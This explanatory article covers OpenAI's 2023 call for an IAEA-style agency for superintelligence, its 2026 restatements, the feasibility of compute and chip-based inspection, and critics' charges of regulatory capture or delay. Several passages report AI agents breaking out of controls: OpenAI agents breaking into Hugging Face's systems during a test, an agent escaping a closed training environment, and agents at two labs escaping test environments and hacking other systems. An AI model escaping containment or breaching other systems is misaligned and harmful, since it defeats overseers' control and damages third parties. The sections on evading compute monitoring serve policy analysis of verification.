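# OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency to oversee superintelligence, and its critics

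## What OpenAI proposed in 2023 and how it has restated the idea since

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a short policy post called *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote it with its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). They argued that the world would probably need an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

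Some critics found the proposal vague or thought AI was too different from nuclear material for the comparison to be useful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which rules or a regulator come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics also complained that talk of superintelligence distracted from harm AI was already doing. OpenAI has nevertheless kept returning to the idea, and its leaders restated it repeatedly during 2026. Their versions differ on who would belong to the international body and what it could do.

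### Background

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gained users faster than almost any earlier consumer software, and within months legislators in several countries were asking what rules such systems needed.

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed three. Congress should create an agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and can revoke the licence. Safety standards should be based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other machines. Independent experts should also audit the models, so that the company and the agency are not the only judges. He also said that the United States should lead but that effective rules would have to be global. He conceded that this might sound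 naive, and cited the IAEA as a precedent.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, four years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such a body to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The technology behind nuclear power stations can also help a country make bombs, and Eisenhower had in mind a bargain in which countries would get the technology for civilian use in return for accepting checks. The agency therefore promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. It checks through safeguards, a system of declarations, material accounts and inspections. Inspectors work under agreements that states sign with the agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to sign one. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can curtail assistance and report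 the state to the UN Security Council. The agency has no troops and cannot impose economic sanctions.

### The post of May 2023

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever set out the international part of the idea in fewer than a thousand words. They began by saying it was "conceivable" that within ten years, or by 2033, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations at the time they were writing.

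They argued that superintelligence would be more powerful, for good and for ill, than any technology people had dealt with before. Because it might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, they concluded that society could not just react after problems arose. They gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as other technologies of this kind. The risks of 2023's AI also needed attention, they wrote, but superintelligence would need special treatment.

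The companies that train the most capable AI models of their day, usually called frontier developers, would first have to coordinate. OpenAI suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that brought in many of the existing efforts, or that "we could collectively agree" to hold the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. The wording leaves open whether companies or countries would sign. The limit would apply to the speed of progress, not to the level AI might finally reach. The post gives no figure for the limit and no method of measuring capability. In either case, individual companies would still have to behave extremely responsibly.

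Then came the agency. "We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts," the three wrote. Any project above a certain threshold would fall under an international authority. The threshold could be a level of capability or a level of resources such as compute, which is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations. The authority would have four main powers:

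- to inspect AI systems;
- to require audits;
- to test whether a project complies with safety standards;
- to restrict how widely a developer may deploy a system, and to set the level of security around it.

The list closes with "etc.", so the three evidently did not regard it as complete.

Any such agreement depends on verification, which means checking that a party is complying without having to take its word. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever covered this in one sentence, saying that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way and gave "some hope" that the idea might be workable. They suggested that companies could first voluntarily begin to do some of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then implement it. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. They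 did not name the countries that would have to join, and they proposed no penalty for a developer or a state that turned inspectors away.

Besides coordination and inspection, the world would need the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. The three called this an open research question that OpenAI and others were putting much effort into. An agency could test a system against a safety standard only if somebody knew how to write the standard and build a system that met it.

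The three also wanted the agency to leave less capable models alone. They wrote that companies, as well as open-source projects whose models anyone can use and modify, should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences, audits or similar burdens. They said the systems of 2023 would create great value and that their risks seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. Applying the same standards to weaker systems, they argued, would dilute the attention that the most powerful ones deserved. Altman had made the same distinction in the Senate, where he proposed licences only for efforts above a certain scale.

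OpenAI wanted strong public oversight of systems above the capability threshold. It said people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, and that each user should have a lot of control over how the AI behaves within those wide bounds. Altman and his co-authors admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for making these decisions, but said OpenAI would experiment with some. Three days later, the company offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams with ideas for such a mechanism.

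The post ends with OpenAI's two reasons for building superintelligence at all. OpenAI expected it to bring economic growth, a better quality of life, and help with problems that people have not solved alone. It also thought that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the rewards were enormous, the cost of building superintelligence fell each year, and the number of groups working on it was rising fast. The three argued that preventing it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

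### Restatements in 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman again called for an international body similar to the IAEA, along with immediate safeguards, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) reports him saying that AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics since his previous visit to India. He predicted that by 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than existed outside them. He also warned that centralising AI was dangerous and wanted access to it spread widely. The 2023 post had mentioned public oversight but had not presented concentrated power as a danger in itself.

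On 13 May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported a US-led international body that would include China. The 2023 post had not named a leading country or any members.

On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out a general plan for the company in *Built for broad benefit*. Jakub Pachocki had by then replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. They wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. It should let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. Slowing development, which had been one of two options for coordination in 2023, was now a purpose of the organisation. Altman and Pachocki left out the IAEA, inspections, audits and the threshold.

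They wanted coordination because companies and countries find it hard to escape the incentives of competition. They also expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and OpenAI was itself trying to build an automated researcher. They thought that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research.

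Later in June, the leaders of the Group of Seven large industrial democracies met AI executives over lunch at their summit in France. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first of the chief executives to speak. Lehane said afterwards that support was growing for a forum in which "the different democratic countries" could work towards standards. He hoped the standards would also help secure those countries' continued access to frontier models. The membership he described was narrower than the one he had described in May.

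Altman made the case in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him calling for a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The 2023 post had offered no such reward for joining. Altman thought the forum could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. His models still included the IAEA, along with global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, he argued that rival powers had governed dangerous technologies together before.

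The same month, 1,386 employees of several AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. The comments published beside the statement include ones from Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, and John Schulman, who is thanked in the 2023 post.

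On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international technical standards that each government could decide whether and how to put into its own law. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). In 2023, OpenAI had wanted an international authority that could itself restrict deployment. For national rules, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had committed the company on 9 September to seeking mandatory safety requirements from Congress, with obligations that depend on a model's capability. OpenAI would continue to support state laws until Congress acted.

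The paper's main concern was recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. The company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. The standards could cover three areas, as Constantin reports:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research inside an AI company already runs autonomously;
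- how people should oversee that research, including which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents on a common scale of severity.

OpenAI proposed that this work run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and through national industry bodies, rather than through a new agency. It would build on existing AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, France, India, Japan and Kenya, but not China. American and Chinese officials had, however, just discussed a separate channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

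On 23 September, Altman took the proposals to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman told the Council that the two main dangers were losing control of the future to AI and letting AI concentrate power in too few hands. He rejected any level of catastrophic risk, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%, and said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Verification was again one of the aims, but countries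 would carry it out using shared standards. Altman also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said the standards should not entrench the leading companies.

*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, also took up the employees' phrase about pacing. It listed "pacing the frontier" as one of three tasks for policymakers. This would combine joint action by the leading labs with government measures to change incentives, make monitoring easier and encourage countries to collaborate. OpenAI promised concrete proposals soon.

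**30 November.** On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Altman said in a statement on X that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These limits would cap the level of capability, rather than its yearly rate of growth as OpenAI had suggested in 2023. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold.

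AI labs would agree on the thresholds among themselves. OpenAI had earlier suggested that frontier labs adopt shared safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards. It now argued that without common rules the cautious labs would fall behind. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to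 a lab that did not.

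## Whether an agency like the IAEA could inspect AI development

An international agency could probably inspect the large data centres that train today's most capable models, if governments let it in. It would struggle to find smaller data centres, and nobody yet knows how to test whether a superintelligence is safe. The hardest part would be getting the United States and China to accept inspectors.

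In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress how much the two technologies differ. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Some of the IAEA's tasks carry over to AI much better than others.

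### Setting a threshold

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert that much between visits. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these figures depend partly on money and politics. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds. Still, physics keeps the threshold within a narrow range, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

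OpenAI's post did not specify a numerical threshold, but legislators have since set some. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international controls. Four include a ban on training above some limit, and those limits span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

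The lowest training limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a halt led by the United States and China. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they prefer to set the limit low. It would rule out any new model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

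Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes it hard to choose a threshold for inspection. They allow that superintelligence, the case OpenAI had in mind, might be an exception, but that does not help a regulator who must set a numerical threshold before anyone has built a superintelligence.

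Compute measures the resources used to train a model, and a clever developer can get a better model from the same amount. Perplexity, which OpenAI suggested in November 2026, would measure how well the model itself predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Ordinary perplexity cannot go below 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale, such as a logarithmic one.

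Perplexity may track ability better than compute does, but an inspector would need access to the model to measure it, and all the labs would have to use the same test text. Pachocki wanted other measurements used alongside it. He did not say what the first limit should be, and he left the labs to check one another's safety claims.

### Finding every project above it

For decades the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. After these failures, governments agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. National intelligence agencies also give the agency tips. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system.

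The IAEA works slowly. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared, in only 75 states. The number was again 75 in 2025, with evaluations still under way in another 63 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

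In a June 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Mike Watson wrote that if the alarmists are right about AI and rely on an IAEA-style solution, "we're already doomed". Baker describes a less bleak record. Inspectors missed secret facilities, but in each case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. An agency for superintelligence might have less time to discover a secret programme.

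Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis thought an agency like the IAEA would have nothing to look for if it inspected AI development. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), they pointed out that a nuclear bomb needs particular materials, which leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. They doubted that anyone could contain AI, because it is software that people can copy and spread.

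That argument is stronger for a finished model than for training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. An agency could count new chips as they left the factory. Horowitz and Kahn reply in AI Frontiers that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite export controls, and that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible for now, but that finding those already in circulation is harder.

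Suppose the agency is looking for a developer that is training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice, the job takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts.

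The table shows what the same capability would require in later years if training methods became three times as efficient each year. The cost is based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips, for 90 days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW | $335 million |
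| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW | $110 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | $37 million |

The assumptions are reasonable but not exact. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and Meta reported using 38% to 43% of that capacity when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. Nvidia's later chips are more than twice as fast, so a developer who had them would need fewer than half as many. Koopmanschap and Barten assume only 1 kilowatt per chip, which would lower the starting figure to 32 megawatts.

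The threefold gain matters most and is the least certain. It comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, not how dangerous they are. Given that paper's range of uncertainty, the number of chips after three years could be from about 200 to 5,400.

All of those numbers fall below the size at which a data centre is easy to find, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs large water-cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. In the one test they rely on, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

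On the table's assumptions, in about 13 months better methods would let a project big enough to spot today use fewer than 10,000 chips. A patient developer could also start now with 10,000 chips and finish the same project in about 290 days. Someone might also hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

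OpenAI's hope that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way" is therefore reasonable for the most advanced projects, which need the largest data centres. If one of these projects produced the first superintelligence, the agency would at least know where to look. It would have much more trouble with the developers who followed a few years later, because it would have to lower the threshold every year and monitor a growing number of ordinary data centres. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. OpenAI had wanted to spare smaller developers the burden of such monitoring.

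To deal with the problem, Scher and colleagues propose also restricting research that makes training more efficient and banning anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Both measures go far beyond anything in OpenAI's post.

### Inspecting and testing

Inspectors at a nuclear plant measure the nuclear material, compare it with the operator's records and check that the building matches its plans. An AI inspector would need to find out what thousands of chips had been computing, preferably without seeing the owner's confidential information.

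Baker argues that governments could make inspecting AI development about as manageable as nuclear inspection. Mechanisms built into the chips would provide evidence of how developers had used the chips, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. He roughly estimates that the direct cost would be similar to that of nuclear inspections or lower. States have also accepted worse intrusions, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But his case depends on engineers developing methods that are secure, private and affordable, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they can expand it when they want to.

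Baker and colleagues later described six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One would be inside the chips, two would use external devices to monitor them, and the others would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Inspectors could fit the external devices to existing chips, so insecure ones would not need replacing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, given the political will and some help from the countries under inspection. They warn that it is hard to tell what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide this. If everything else failed at a known site, the operator could cut the power.

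An agency could plausibly check how much compute a developer used and whether it ran the tests it reported. Checking whether the model is safe is harder, because the safety standard that OpenAI wanted the agency to apply does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues say that regulators and standards bodies do not know how to align such a system with human values any more than its developers do, which is one reason they want to halt development until somebody does. The lack of a standard is a more serious objection than the intangibility of software, because inspectors need to know what to measure, as nuclear inspectors do when they weigh plutonium to see whether any is missing.

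### Restricting a project

The IAEA cannot close a plant or force its way into one. Afina and Lewis called its inspections extraordinarily successful except in Iraq, but noted that it had not reversed North Korea's nuclear programme. In June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

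The missing material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran has enriched uranium to as much as 60%. If all 440 kg is at that level, it contains about ten significant quantities. The amount is known because inspectors measured the stock earlier, but they have not been able to return for a year and a half. The training run in the example above takes 90 days, about the time between the IAEA board's quarterly meetings.

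OpenAI's proposed agency would have been able to limit how widely a developer deployed a model, a power the IAEA lacks. The European Commission now has a similar power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). This gives the Commission leverage over American companies that want European customers.

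The Commission has less power over a model that a company keeps to itself. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission cannot act during testing, when a superintelligence would first exist.

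The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Six of the companies, including OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

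OpenAI's 2023 post described two preliminary steps, voluntary action and then national rules. Both have begun, though the EU's binding powers came before the American promises. In the American version, companies will hire their own auditors. Neither the EU nor the American arrangement provides for international inspectors in data centres.

### Getting states to join

The IAEA's inspection rules are a poor model for AI because they would largely exempt the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and these states let the agency inspect only selected facilities. The agency mostly checks that other countries do not acquire nuclear weapons.

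The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, are a better precedent. Each side reported its missiles and inspected the other's, and Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the United States and China would be the first members of a governing council and each could gather its own evidence about the other. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could face sanctions if they refused.

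Ian Stewart, a nuclear non-proliferation researcher, argued in June 2023 that states would first have to agree on the threat. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), he wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Governments take the possibility more seriously now, as the Security Council's September 2026 meeting showed, but they still disagree about what to do.

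Rivals also have to believe that an agreement is fair. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China could easily raise the Soviet objection to OpenAI's recent calls for a US-led body.

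An agreement to send inspectors into American and Chinese data centres looks unlikely for now. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which gives the US government a reason to continue. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

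Smaller steps are more plausible. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, much as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would fit this approach, although each government would learn only what the other chose to report.

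## Whether the proposal served OpenAI's own interests

Some critics said OpenAI wanted strict rules because these would keep smaller companies and open-source developers out of the market. Others said it called for a distant global agency because this placed no burden on the company and put off rules for the products it was already selling. OpenAI's conduct since 2022 barely supports the charge that it wanted to keep competitors out and fits the charge of delay much better. In 2026, however, the company began to support some binding rules in the United States.

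### Barriers or delay

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, made the best-known case that AI companies wanted barriers to competition. He published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's post. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers sold more when the legal shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source.

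Two prominent AI researchers said much the same in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away, so he, like Andreessen, had interests of his own.

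The charge of delay came mostly from people who wanted more regulation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME in June 2023 that OpenAI kept asking politicians to regulate it and boasting about its safety work, but refused when somebody proposed making that work the legal minimum.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour when a legislature proposes licences and expensive tests. A company that wants barriers should support them, because it can afford them and its smaller rivals cannot, while a company that wants delay should oppose them and argue for action by a different government or at a later date. A company cannot both support and oppose the same bill, though it could want barriers one year and delay the next.

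Neither motive would make the agency a bad idea, since an inspectorate could make OpenAI richer and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's motives matter because the proposal left so much undecided, including the threshold for oversight and what counts as a safe model. Governments would probably ask OpenAI for advice on both.

### Who would have paid

On its face, the 2023 proposal was poorly suited to keeping out competitors. It would have placed the heaviest duties on OpenAI and the few companies closest to it in capability, while OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller developers and open-source projects. A limit on how fast capability could grow at the frontier would also have hurt the leader most, because companies behind the frontier could have kept improving at full speed until they caught up.

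The exemption would have ended, however, just when a smaller company became a serious rival. A start-up could have built weaker models without a licence, but once it crossed the threshold it would have had to satisfy the international authority with far less money and staff than OpenAI. Open-source developers would have been worse off. Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so an authority that could restrict deployment might never have allowed an open release above the threshold. Ng and LeCun therefore had reason to worry, even though the proposal exempted the open-source models of 2023.

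The text more closely fits the charge that OpenAI wanted to delay regulation. The proposal called for the agency only "eventually", after voluntary steps, and the agency would not have overseen anything OpenAI was then selling, including GPT-4, which was two months old.

The national licensing agency that Altman had proposed in the Senate six days earlier could have affected OpenAI sooner than an international one. His and the company's actions when governments proposed actual rules are better evidence of what they wanted.

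### What OpenAI did when governments proposed rules

OpenAI began lobbying on the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent European officials a seven-page paper, which TIME obtained and published in June 2023. Legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI as high risk, which would have required its makers to manage risks, keep detailed documentation and arrange for human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses.

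OpenAI had a reasonable point, since the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. Its approach would also have moved much of the cost to its customers. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not label general-purpose systems high risk, and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties.

On 24 May 2023, two days after the post on superintelligence, Altman told reporters in London that the current draft of the EU's AI Act would over-regulate. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI resisted the finished law less than some competitors did. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, and Meta refused to sign.

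OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels against the high-risk label is only weak evidence that it was not trying to keep competitors out. A company with that aim might have welcomed the label, because a start-up would have struggled with the paperwork, but in 2022 OpenAI was itself small beside Google.

California's bill SB 1047 is a better test because it resembled OpenAI's proposal. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Most start-ups would have been far below the threshold, and nobody would have needed a licence.

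OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Kwon wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that leaving would not help a company, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, and that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

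Andreessen's firm, Ng and LeCun also campaigned against SB 1047. They had accused AI companies of using fear to regulate open source out of the market, but now OpenAI, too, opposed a bill that would have put safety duties on the largest developers. OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain with the barrier theory, but the delay theory predicts it. However, that August OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated material.

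Kwon's argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had later asked Congress to impose similar duties. OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules, counting 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. Under its proposal, companies would in return cooperate voluntarily with the federal government.

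In May 2023 Altman asked a group of senators to license powerful AI. On 8 May 2025 he testified before a different group, the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU and require government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind. Much of the hearing was about staying ahead of China, whose developers had improved quickly, and American companies could have lost their lead during a slow approval process. But his answer makes it hard to believe that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because a state proposed it.

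In August 2025 Brockman, who had co-written the 2023 post, and Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network began with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Brockman gave $25 million of his own money. He later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

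The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helped to fund, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the analysis by The Intercept that produced these figures. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

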